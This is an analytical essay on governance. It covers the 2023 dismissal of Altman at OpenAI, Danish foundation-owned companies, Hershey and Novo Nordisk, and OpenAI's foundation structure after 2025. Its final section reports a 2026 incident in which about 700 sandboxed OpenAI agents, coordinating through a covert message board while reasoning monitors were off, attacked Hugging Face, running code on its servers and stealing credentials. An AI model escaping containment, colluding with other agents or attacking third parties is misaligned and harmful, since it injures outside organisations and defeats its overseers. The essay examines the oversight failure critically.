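Investors had not agreed to the risk the board took by dismissing Altman, and nobody consulted them about it. But the company survived, and its valuation shows no clear sign of damage. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was back on at the same $86 billion valuation.

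*Amoral Drift* puts the value at $80 billion when the sale closed in February 2024. Taken literally, that would be a fall of about 7 percent. But press reports before the dismissal had put the company's value at $80 billion to $90 billion, so the difference may just reflect loose reporting.

OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025 and $852 billion by May 2026 (GeekWire; Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). These figures can't show what OpenAI would have been worth without the crisis, because the whole industry boomed. They also overstate the gains of earlier investors, because new investors bought part of the company in the meantime. But they are hard to reconcile with lasting harm on the scale that investors feared.

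OpenAI's structure may have deterred some investors. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* quotes a letter in which OpenAI's lawyers said that "many potential investors" had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its unusual governance. The lawyers had a motive to say this because they were asking the state to accept a new structure, and Bloomberg had reported that investors wanted to put more into one of those rounds than OpenAI would take. Any investors who did stay away might have disliked the cap on profits more than the board.

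### Accountable to whom?

The board looks very accountable if judged by results. It reversed its decision within five days and most of the directors who had made it left, probably sooner than shareholders could have voted them out. Altman later called the episode a governance failure because the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", California Insider reports.

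OpenAI's employees and Microsoft, which supplied its servers, forced the board to reverse Altman's dismissal. Microsoft was also the largest investor, but its influence came mainly from offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. The venture funds had tried and failed to persuade the board. They benefited because that week they wanted the same thing as the staff, who hoped to sell them shares. Investors and employees would not be natural allies in a dispute over pay, and the funds and Microsoft might disagree about what OpenAI should charge for its technology or pay for Microsoft's servers.

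The employees' threat to resign also protected investors only because the directors gave in. If the directors had held out and the employees had resigned, the funds that had invested in OpenAI would have lost most of the value the threat was supposed to save. Shareholders who vote out a board don't run this risk, because they still own a working company afterward. A board that cared less about OpenAI's survival could have refused to give in, at the investors' expense.

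Pressure of this kind is also a poor test of whether a board was right. Sutskever had written the case against Altman, and Murati also had misgivings. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Both still signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Sutskever has said he signed to save the company, not because he had changed his mind about the complaints.

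Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors came closer to what Fried and Reiter mean by functional accountability. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had rejected some candidates and approved others. He said he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he didn't think the problem was safety. But Microsoft could not dictate the result: its president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to let Summers decide Altman's future, and Summers joined the board anyway. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* adds that Nadella denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft was trying to stabilize OpenAI.

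Taylor testified that the outgoing directors formally appointed their successors. The new board therefore had the same legal independence from investors as the old one. Microsoft received an observer's seat but no right to remove directors. To discipline the board again, investors would have needed another crisis in which the staff took their side.

### Safety or trust

News reports in 2023 often described the dismissal as a fight between people who wanted to release products quickly and people who feared the technology. Fried and Reiter rely partly on those reports when they say that concern about safety apparently contributed to the decision. But Toner, one of the directors, wrote soon afterwards that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI down.

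The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. After dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, the firm concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that the directors had moved too fast to warn important people, make a full inquiry or hear Altman's side.

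OpenAI never published the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), and the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. This is a reason to be cautious about the finding that his conduct did not require removal. It is less of a reason to doubt the finding that the old board's public statement "accurately recounted" its reasons, because that finding did not help Altman. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman*, 2024).

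The testimony in 2026 mostly supports the directors' account of their motives. Toner described "a pattern of behavior", rather than a single cause, that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors doubted whether they could believe what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She and Toner had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on social media. Altman replied that he had told the board for months about plans for a chat product, but had probably not emailed it about that release. He blamed "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive anyone.

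These witnesses were not neutral, since Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats and Murati and Sutskever had started rival companies. But Sutskever still had a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion when he testified, so he stood to lose money if his evidence hurt the company.

If a chief executive's word is unreliable, the board also can't judge whether a product is safe, even if every product so far has been. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman once falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Outside directors can't test models themselves and depend on managers to report such things. Sutskever connected trust and safety in his document, accusing Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence".

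The directors most likely dismissed Altman because they no longer believed him, and this probably mattered so much to them partly because their mission was safety. No witness has identified a particular dangerous product that the directors were trying to stop.

### Did the dismissal backfire?

Fried and Reiter's claim that the dismissal backfired assumes that the aim was to make OpenAI safer. If the immediate aim was a chief executive the board could supervise, the dismissal failed even more plainly. Of the directors who distrusted Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

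Some of that failure came from how the directors acted rather than from their lack of accountability. They had a long document setting out their case but gave the public one vague sentence, and Nadella testified that he could not get a straight answer from them. They told Murati less than a day in advance and had not secured her lasting support. With the same legal powers, they could have prepared Microsoft and the senior staff, though Altman might then have heard of the plan and organized resistance first.

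How oversight changed afterwards is less clear. The new board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened a whistleblower hotline and created more committees, including one devoted to the mission. In March 2024 it added three people with experience running large organizations. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the directors who arrived after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. They may have been less able to judge the technology, even if they were better at running a board.

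OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to keep very powerful AI under control, soon after Sutskever left in May 2024. Later that year it also dissolved Campbell's team, which worked on preparing for AGI. Campbell said the mission would be hard to achieve without such work. The loss of these teams fits the claim that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe, but commercial pressure had been building for years. Murati wrote in her 2022 notes that the goal people inside the company cited most often was $100 million in revenue, which Altman said OpenAI had to reach to secure Microsoft's next investment. OpenAI might have cut the same teams even if the board had not dismissed Altman.

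## Listed companies controlled by foundations

Danish foundations offer the longest record of companies controlled by people who have no personal stake and whom investors cannot remove. One has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since 1882, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit board had controlled a business with outside investors for less than five years when it dismissed Altman. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies and 70 percent of the value of its stock market.

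American examples are rarer, because a 1969 tax law generally stops private foundations from holding more than 20 percent of a company's votes. The chocolate maker Hershey, which a charitable trust controls, is a prominent exception.

### How a Danish industrial foundation works

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a controlling stake in a business. The company's founder usually gives it the shares late in life, and Danish law makes the gift irrevocable. The founder picks the first board, which then normally chooses its own successors. Some charters reserve seats for the founder's descendants or let an outside body appoint board members. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences, for example, appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation.

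Foundation directors receive a fixed fee and no shares or options. In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, the fee averaged just over $13,000 a year, about a third of what directors of listed companies earned. The directors' average age was 64, so most were probably not trying to impress a future employer.

Investors have almost no power over the foundations that control listed companies. They cannot vote foundation directors out, and nobody can buy control of the company unless the foundation agrees to sell. Private parties generally cannot sue the directors for mismanagement either. A government regulator checks that each foundation follows the law and its own charter, but it can replace directors only for gross violations, not for running a company badly.

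Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, is the best-known listed company controlled by a foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 percent of the company's shares through a holding company but has about 77 percent of the votes, because most of the foundation's shares carry ten times as many votes as those the public can buy. It can therefore choose every director except those whom employees elect. The Danish Business Authority supervises the foundation.

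Fried and Reiter list the foundation's four purposes. The first is to provide a stable basis for the business and research of Novo Nordisk and related companies. The others are to support medical research, hospital research on diabetes in Denmark, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

### Profits under foundation control

Hansmann and Thomsen summarize several studies of Danish companies, covering 1982 to 2008. Foundation-owned companies earned about the same average return on equity as family-owned companies and companies with many small shareholders, and their profits fluctuated less. Studies in Germany and Sweden reached similar conclusions. These findings differ from Jensen and Meckling's theory, which suggests that foundation-owned companies should do badly.

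Return on equity measures how well a company uses its owners' money, but an outside investor also cares about the share price. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, looked at stock returns and market values in Denmark from 1996 to 1999. According to Hansmann and Thomsen's summary of the evidence, listed companies controlled by foundations tend to resemble other listed companies in stock returns and in market value relative to assets, even after adjusting for risk.

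These averages combine smaller foundation-owned companies, which tend to be less profitable than comparable businesses, with larger ones, which tend to be more profitable.

The comparisons also have selection problems, and the most serious one flatters the foundations. Foreign companies often buy successful Danish businesses, which then leave the stock exchange and drop out of the comparison. Foundations generally refuse to sell. Suppose ten conventional companies earn an average of 10 percent, and the best two earn 20 percent each. If foreign buyers take those two, the average for the other eight is

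(10 × 10% − 2 × 20%) ÷ 8 = 7.5%.

A foundation-owned company that earns 8 percent would now look better than average, although it earns less than the original group did.

High returns can also be a sign of missed opportunities. A foundation that wants to keep control can't let its company issue unlimited new shares, so the company may have to pass up good projects. If it invests $100 million at 15 percent and turns down a second $100 million project that would earn 10 percent, it reports a higher average return than a company that does both, but it makes $15 million a year instead of $25 million.

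Founders also tend to leave successful companies to foundations, so these companies may have started with an advantage. Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that this explains much, since foundations had owned half of the companies in their sample for more than 50 years. But the sample includes only companies still operating in 2006, so it leaves out any that had already failed under a foundation.

The record of Denmark's savings banks is a reason not to assume that foundation control works everywhere. A 1988 law let savings associations become companies controlled by foundations. Of the 17 that did so, only six survived to 2009, and critics partly blamed poor supervision by the foundations' directors. Hansmann and Thomsen left banks out of their main sample, mostly for accounting reasons. They suggest that the banks' directors, unlike those of industrial foundations, had no successful founder whose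 work they felt responsible for continuing.

### How far apart the two boards should be

Hansmann and Thomsen compared foundations with one another because foundation-owned and conventional companies are hard to compare fairly. They followed 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, each with a foundation that held more than half of the votes. Some foundations had a board quite distinct from the company's, but at 39 percent of the companies the two boards overlapped completely, so the foundation's directors were supposed to supervise themselves.

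Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned an average of 6.4 percent on their assets before interest and tax, compared with 3.8 percent for those that shared three or more. Returns were highest when company directors held some of the foundation's seats but no more than a quarter, which usually meant one or two people. Companies that shared no directors with their foundation earned less, possibly because the foundation knew too little about the business.

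Hansmann and Thomsen also combined board separation with five other features, such as a stock market listing and a separate office for the foundation, into an index of how clearly a foundation could judge its company from the outside. Each additional point on the index was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average return was 5 percent.

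It is less clear that separation caused the higher returns, because a profitable company can more easily afford a separate board and office. When Hansmann and Thomsen looked only at changes within each company over time, the index had no significant effect, but it changed so little that this test was unlikely to detect one. In 84 companies for which they could reconstruct the 1998 index, that index predicted profits in 2003–2008, while 1998 profits did not predict the later index. This makes it less likely that profits led to the structure, but some lasting difference between the companies could still explain both. Hansmann and Thomsen think the gap between 6.4 and 3.8 percent is too large to be due entirely to separate boards.

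Foundations also owned 58 percent of these companies outright, so most had no outside investors. Only 13 percent had publicly traded shares. The study is therefore better evidence about whether foundations can supervise a business than about how they treat other shareholders whose interests differ from theirs. Two conflicts at listed companies are more informative about that treatment.

### Hershey in 2002

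Milton Hershey, who founded the chocolate company, left his fortune to a trust that supports a boarding school for needy children. A few years after the conflict, the trust owned about 30 percent of the company's shares but controlled more than 75 percent of the votes, according to *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008). More than half of the trust's $8.8 billion in assets was in Hershey stock, so a bad decade for the company could have hurt the school.

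The trustees had decided to reduce this risk by selling control of the company. The office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had reportedly urged them in December 2001 to diversify, though not to sell the company. When *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the plan on July 25, 2002, Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day.

Residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs and organized a campaign called "Derail the Sale". Fisher, who was running for governor, joined the opposition and asked a court to stop the trustees. His main witness, a former chief executive of the company, predicted that a buyer would cut jobs and might close the old factory in town. The trustees replied that the trust existed for the school, and that nothing in its founding document required them to keep the company or look after the local economy. On September 4 the judge temporarily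 blocked any sale.

The trustees appealed and kept collecting bids. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. On September 17, after ten hours of argument, the trustees voted 10–7 to reject every offer. The shares fell from $73.81 to $65.00 the next day.

Klick and Sitkoff ran an event study of Hershey's cancelled sale, using the preceding 100 trading days to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. Relative to that baseline, news of the sale raised the shares by about 25.5 percent, and its cancellation lowered them by nearly 12 percent. We lack a comparable study of the Ben & Jerry's boycott.

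A single company's shares can jump for unrelated reasons, so Klick and Sitkoff ran several checks. Three competitors' shares also rose unusually on July 25, but adjusting for this lowered the estimated effect only to 22.6 percent. They also measured Hershey's share price movements on 600 randomly chosen days in other years and found that changes as large as those two were extremely unlikely to occur by chance. The 4 percent fall on the day of the court's order was less conclusive.

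They concluded that blocking the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion of stockholders' wealth, including $850 million that belonged to the trust. Those figures are too high. Klick and Sitkoff multiplied 25.5 percent by the company's value of $10.7 billion after the shares had risen, when they should have used the lower value from the day before. The company's total gain on July 25 was

$10.7 billion × (1 − $62.50 ÷ $78.30) ≈ $2.2 billion.

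On that basis, the trust lost nearly $700 million and other stockholders lost about $1.5 billion. The fall erased most of a gain they had held for eight weeks. At $65.00, the shares were still worth slightly more than before the news, but stockholders had missed the chance to sell to Wrigley for $89.

Klick and Sitkoff treat the jump in Hershey's share price as proof that the trustees had been supervising the company badly, since capable owners would already have made it worth that much. Hansmann and Thomsen object that Hershey's shares had easily beaten both its industry and the wider market over the four years around the event. Both findings can be true, because Wrigley might pay a premium for a well-run company if it expected to save money by combining the two businesses. The premium is a fair measure of what the trust's continued control cost investors, but a poor measure of the trustees'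 performance.

Hershey's trustees had no personal stake in the company, but they wanted the same sale that investors wanted. The Pennsylvania attorney general, who supervises the trust, stopped them, and the aftermath made another attempt less likely. All seven trustees who had voted to continue with the sale left the board, along with three who had voted against it. A new state law required trustees in this position to consider a company's economic importance to its community and to notify the attorney general before selling control. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must now prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary. In 2016 Hershey turned down another large offer, $23 billion from the snack maker Mondelez.

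### Novo Nordisk in 2025

The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk used its power to replace the company's directors. By autumn 2025, the shares had lost more than half their value since mid-2024, as the American company Eli Lilly took customers from Novo Nordisk's drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. The company had already replaced its chief executive in the summer of 2025.

The foundation and the company's board agreed that the board needed new members but disagreed on how many. The board wanted to add some expertise and keep most of its directors. The foundation wanted a much larger change, and its chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, complained that the board had been too slow to recognize how the American market was changing. On October 21 the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would leave. Shareholders elected the foundation's candidates at a special meeting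 on November 14, with Sørensen as the new chair.

Even if every other shareholder had voted against the foundation's candidates, the foundation would have won by about 77 percent to 23. Investors who preferred the old board could only sell their shares, after the price had collapsed.

Yet the foundation behaved much as a large commercial investor might have. It owned 28 percent of the company, so it had borne about 28 percent of shareholders' losses when the share price fell. It blamed the directors for weak business performance, not for neglecting a public mission. Investors who agreed with the foundation got a change of leadership faster than scattered shareholders could probably have organized one.

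Sørensen, who had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive for 16 years, now chaired both the foundation's board and the company's. One shared director is within the range that Hansmann and Thomsen associate with the best returns, but a shared chair gives the foundation less distance from the company it supervises. Denmark has prohibited this arrangement at foundation-owned savings banks since 2011.

### Are these cases different in kind?

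Fried and Reiter distinguish Hershey and Novo Nordisk from OpenAI because the bodies that control those two companies depend on the companies' profits for income, while OpenAI's mission may require giving up profits. They add that Hershey is an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors, unlike OpenAI's, cannot put other goals ahead of stockholders' interests.

*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg) similarly distinguishes nonprofits that control a business for its income from those that control it so that the business itself serves a social purpose. It puts Novo Nordisk and Hershey in the first group and OpenAI, before its 2025 restructuring, in the second. Patagonia belongs to both because one nonprofit receives its profits and another makes sure that it produces clothing sustainably.

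The distinction is sound, but a charity that lives on a company's profits can still want different things from other shareholders:

| Decision | What other shareholders may want | What the foundation or trust may want |
|---|---|---|
| An offer for the whole company | The highest price | To keep control, or to protect a town |
| A risky expansion | To accept the risk, since they own other shares too | A steady income for its charity |
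| Issuing new shares | Money for any worthwhile project | To avoid diluting its votes |
| Paying dividends | Reinvestment, if the company has good projects | Cash now, if its charity needs it |

After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor worried so much about the income of the trust that controlled Hershey that he rationed chocolate and stored cocoa beans instead of building factories to meet growing demand. Klick and Sitkoff think this is partly why the company never caught up with its rivals abroad. Investors missed out on growth even though nobody was sacrificing profit for a cause.

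The 2002 Pennsylvania law requires the Hershey trustees to consider the local economy, which also weakens Fried and Reiter's description of their "sole duty" as keeping money flowing to the trust and its beneficiaries. A mission that suits investors when they buy their shares may suit them less after a legislature or an attorney general reinterprets it.

Still, the conflicts in the table are milder than the one Fried and Reiter fear. The trust gave up nearly $700 million when it abandoned the sale, so keeping the company hurt the school's finances too. A foundation that bears part of every loss has a reason to stop before the losses become ruinous. Eldar and Ørberg suggest that OpenAI has moved toward this model, partly because its foundation now owns 26 percent of the business. But a financial interest restrains a board only if the board is allowed to consider it.

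### What carries over to a mission that costs money

The Danish companies are good evidence that people with no boss and no financial incentive can still be diligent directors. Industrial foundations have put such people in charge of large businesses for generations, and on average those businesses have done about as well as others.

Directors of these foundations have a clear way to tell whether they are succeeding. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, requires its directors first to secure the company's future on a sound economic basis, then to support good causes with what is left. They can judge the first task each year by the company's profits. A board whose task is to make AI benefit humanity has no such figure, so it can go wrong for much longer before anyone can prove it.

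Hansmann and Thomsen's preferred explanation for the foundations' success is that the directors identify with the founder, who wanted the company to prosper, and therefore treat it as if it were their own. Directors who felt equally loyal to a founder who wanted dangerous products held back would be just as conscientious about holding them back. The same loyalty that protects investors in a Danish brewery could therefore cost investors in an AI company a great deal of money.

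Foundation control might still be good for the mission, but the Danish studies can't show that. They measured profits and share prices, and did not examine whether any foundation had made its company give up a lucrative product to protect the public, or whether the public was better off as a result.

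## OpenAI under its foundation since 2025

The OpenAI Foundation, like the trust that controls Hershey, owns a large part of the company and chooses its directors. But when OpenAI's directors decide safety questions, they must ignore what their decisions cost stockholders, including the Foundation.

OpenAI originally proposed, in December 2024, to free the business from the nonprofit's control and leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was already reviewing OpenAI's plans. She and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed for the nonprofit to stay in charge, and OpenAI agreed in May 2025. The restructuring closed that October, after both officials had secured largely the same conditions for not objecting to it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI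 recapitalization* (2025) summarizes Jennings's conditions, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains Bonta's in full.

### The terms

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds them, only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and the Foundation's board can dismiss them at any time. This power does not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns, so it would still choose the whole board if new investors diluted its stake to 5 percent.

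OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the company, issue more Class N shares or weaken the rights that come with them. With some exceptions, it needs the same approval to create other shares whose holders can vote on directors. Investors therefore can't bargain with management for a say over the board unless the Foundation consents.

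According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26 percent of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47 percent. All of them now hold ordinary stock, whose value rises with the company's. The Foundation also has a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The further the price exceeds that target, the more shares the Foundation receives.

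The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's plans, cites a report that the nonprofit owned only about 2 percent of OpenAI in 2023, plus a right to all profits above the investors' caps. Ignoring those distant profits, a decision that destroys $10 billion of OpenAI's value now costs the Foundation $2.6 billion, compared with $200 million in 2023. By Jensen and Meckling's reasoning, this should make the Foundation more careful with investors' money. The coalition fears it will be too careful, because the warrant rewards fast growth and might influence which models the Foundation allows OpenAI to release.

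The restructuring tries to rule out that influence on safety and security decisions. On these issues, OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". On everything else, they have the usual duty of a PBC's directors to balance profit against other interests. Suppose releasing a model would earn $1 billion a month, but two more months of testing would slightly reduce the chance that it helps someone carry out a cyberattack. Directors of another PBC could weigh the $2 billion against the lower risk, while OpenAI's directors may consider only which choice better serves the mission.

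Directors can still take money into account indirectly. A director might argue that the $2 billion serves the mission because it would pay for safety research or keep OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival, and the rule does not clearly exclude that argument. The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues". The coalition regretted that it does not explicitly cover other decisions in which commercial interests may conflict with the mission, such as lobbying.

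The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not to OpenAI Group. It oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require precautions, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. A resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024 defines the committee's powers more fully, but OpenAI has not published it.

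In routine cases, the committee is the last to review a model. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions.

OpenAI also agreed to follow the principles in the OpenAI Charter, a public statement separate from its corporate charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Keeping that promise could cost investors a great deal. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not legally binding on OpenAI Group, because its corporate charter does not include it. But the Foundation could appoint directors who intend to keep the promise.

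### What an investor can do

Investors cannot nominate or elect directors, but they can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. Fried and Reiter put the threshold at two-thirds of the votes that the Foundation does not hold. Not For Private Gain seems to count the Foundation's shares too, since it expects them to make a removal harder. The difference matters. If each share has one vote and the stakes are those of October 2025, the other stockholders have 74 percent of the votes. Without the Foundation's shares, a removal needs

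2/3 × 74% ≈ 49.3% of all shares.

If the Foundation's shares count and it votes against the removal, investors need 66.7 percent of all shares, or about 90 percent of the shares the Foundation does not own. Microsoft could block a removal on its own whether or not the Foundation's shares count, because employees and other investors together had only 47 percent.

OpenAI Group appears to have nine directors, so investors could remove at most three in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Investors could use the vote to embarrass the Foundation or gain leverage in a negotiation, but not to install their own board. The coalition objects even to this limited power, because investors could use it against the directors who care most about the mission.

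Investors can also sue, and they have more to base a claim on than in 2023, because OpenAI Group's directors must consider stockholders' interests when they set prices, buy companies or approve a large contract. A suit over how they strike the balance needs plaintiffs with at least 2 percent of the shares while OpenAI remains unlisted. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that is

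0.02 × $852 billion ≈ $17 billion.

Plaintiffs with that much stock would then have to overcome the strong legal protection that PBC directors enjoy.

If the directors delay a product for safety reasons, investors can't complain that the board gave too little weight to their financial interests, because the charter forbids the board to consider those interests in such decisions. Investors could still argue that a decision had nothing to do with safety. Suppose the board dropped a popular companion chatbot because several directors found it distasteful. Investors might say that this was an ordinary business decision and that the directors should have considered the lost revenue. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions the exemption covers.

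According to the coalition, the restructuring also removed the 2023 exclusion of artificial general intelligence from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

### The same people on both boards

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them also formed the board of OpenAI Group: Bret Taylor, the chair; Sam Altman, the chief executive; Adam D'Angelo; Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Paul Nakasone; Adebayo Ogunlesi; and Nicole Seligman. The eighth, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He can attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and see the same information as its directors, but he cannot vote.

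In July 2026 David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, and gave him the same observer's role at OpenAI Group that Kolter has. Christiano led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in the same field. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI.

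If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also run the company they are supposed to oversee:

9 ÷ 11 ≈ 82%.

In Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish sample, companies did best when their directors held no more than a quarter of the foundation's seats.

The attorneys general had required the Foundation to have a second director who serves only on its board by October 2026. Christiano clearly meets Delaware's version of this condition. California's version requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" in addition to Kolter, and OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" off the company's board. This wording suggests that one of the seven would give up a seat at OpenAI Group. By appointing a newcomer, the Foundation added an independent director without asking any existing director to choose between the boards.

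Critics object that most of the Foundation's board would have to use its main power, dismissing OpenAI Group's directors, against themselves or close colleagues. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the power is "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. It would mostly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Weissman goes too far, since the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, although it could not make the dismissal last.

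OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who know the business are harder for managers to mislead, but that justifies sharing a few directors rather than nine.

The overlap extends to the committee. Fortune (2025) reported that all three of Kolter's fellow members sat on the company's board. If those three have stayed, Kolter and Christiano are the only two of the five members who serve just the Foundation. The other three must ignore stockholders' interests when they judge a model's safety but consider them when they decide its price. The attorneys general require annual training on these separate duties, and the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

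In 2023 OpenAI stated that its independent directors held no equity, but the memorandum does not require this, limit directors' pay or disclose what they receive. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning that they don't work for the company and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. The board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) finds, however, that most members of the two boards have other ties to OpenAI's business, such as running a company that is a large customer or holding interests in the AI sector. Vélez and Vince both run companies that OpenAI presents on its website as customers. A director with no OpenAI shares may therefore still have a commercial reason to want OpenAI to keep supplying its products.

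### As free to harm investors as in 2023?

Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry, that the Foundation's directors can still harm investors as badly as their predecessors nearly did. The law now gives investors even less protection on safety questions, because the new board must disregard their interests, whereas the old board was only permitted to put the mission first.

Dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, has become harder, though. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that a bylaw from October 2025 requires the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The report relies on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who, as Piedmont Exedra notes, was an expert witness for Elon Musk in the suit against OpenAI, but there is little room for bias in describing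 a voting threshold. With eight nonemployee directors, a dismissal would take six votes, so three directors could block it.

A majority of the Foundation could get around this by first replacing the three. That would take longer and be hard to keep secret, so employees and investors would have time to react. The bylaw reduces the risk of another sudden dismissal, but it also protects a chief executive whom investors might want removed.

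The overlap between the two boards gives investors some further protection, since people who run a business rarely want to wreck it. But the conditions set a minimum number of directors who serve the Foundation alone, and no maximum, so over time the Foundation could fill both boards with people who have no attachment to the business.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A crisis in the summer of 2026 tested the new terms. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events, partly from OpenAI's own reports. OpenAI was training and testing unreleased models in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet and away from one another. From May 12, about 1,200 AI agents working on separate tasks exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. In July, about 700 of them took part in a weekend attack on Hugging Face,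 a platform where developers share AI models. They ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

OpenAI's staff seem to have made the important decisions. One team noticed the messages in May but did not understand them. On June 27 the people responding to suspicious activity traced it to a test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4 agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing the models' hacking skills three days later. The automated monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

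Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. In August the company announced new safeguards and slower training, and on August 28 it restarted its largest training run.

The coalition thinks the attack calls into question whether OpenAI's directors are following the rule to consider only the mission. The attack may also be a sign of a more basic problem, which is that the rule only limits what directors may consider when they make a decision, and there is no evidence that anyone asked them to make the decisions involved. A board that cared only about profit would also have wanted to prevent an attack that could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. The coalition notes that models from Anthropic and Meta, which have different structures, have also broken into other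 organizations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

Better supervision would require staff. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI Group must provide staff and other resources free of charge if the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission, and the Foundation's board has the final say on what it needs. If the committee lacks staff, the board can therefore get them from the company. Taylor may not think they are needed. Asked in court whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

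Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said that nobody had pushed back. These are the only known times the Foundation has delayed OpenAI's products, and his testimony does not establish how much the delays cost.

The coalition's judgments on the main conditions come from an opponent of the restructuring, but they are not uniformly negative:

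| Condition | Not For Private Gain's view in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove directors | Compliant |
| The committee can halt a release | Compliant |
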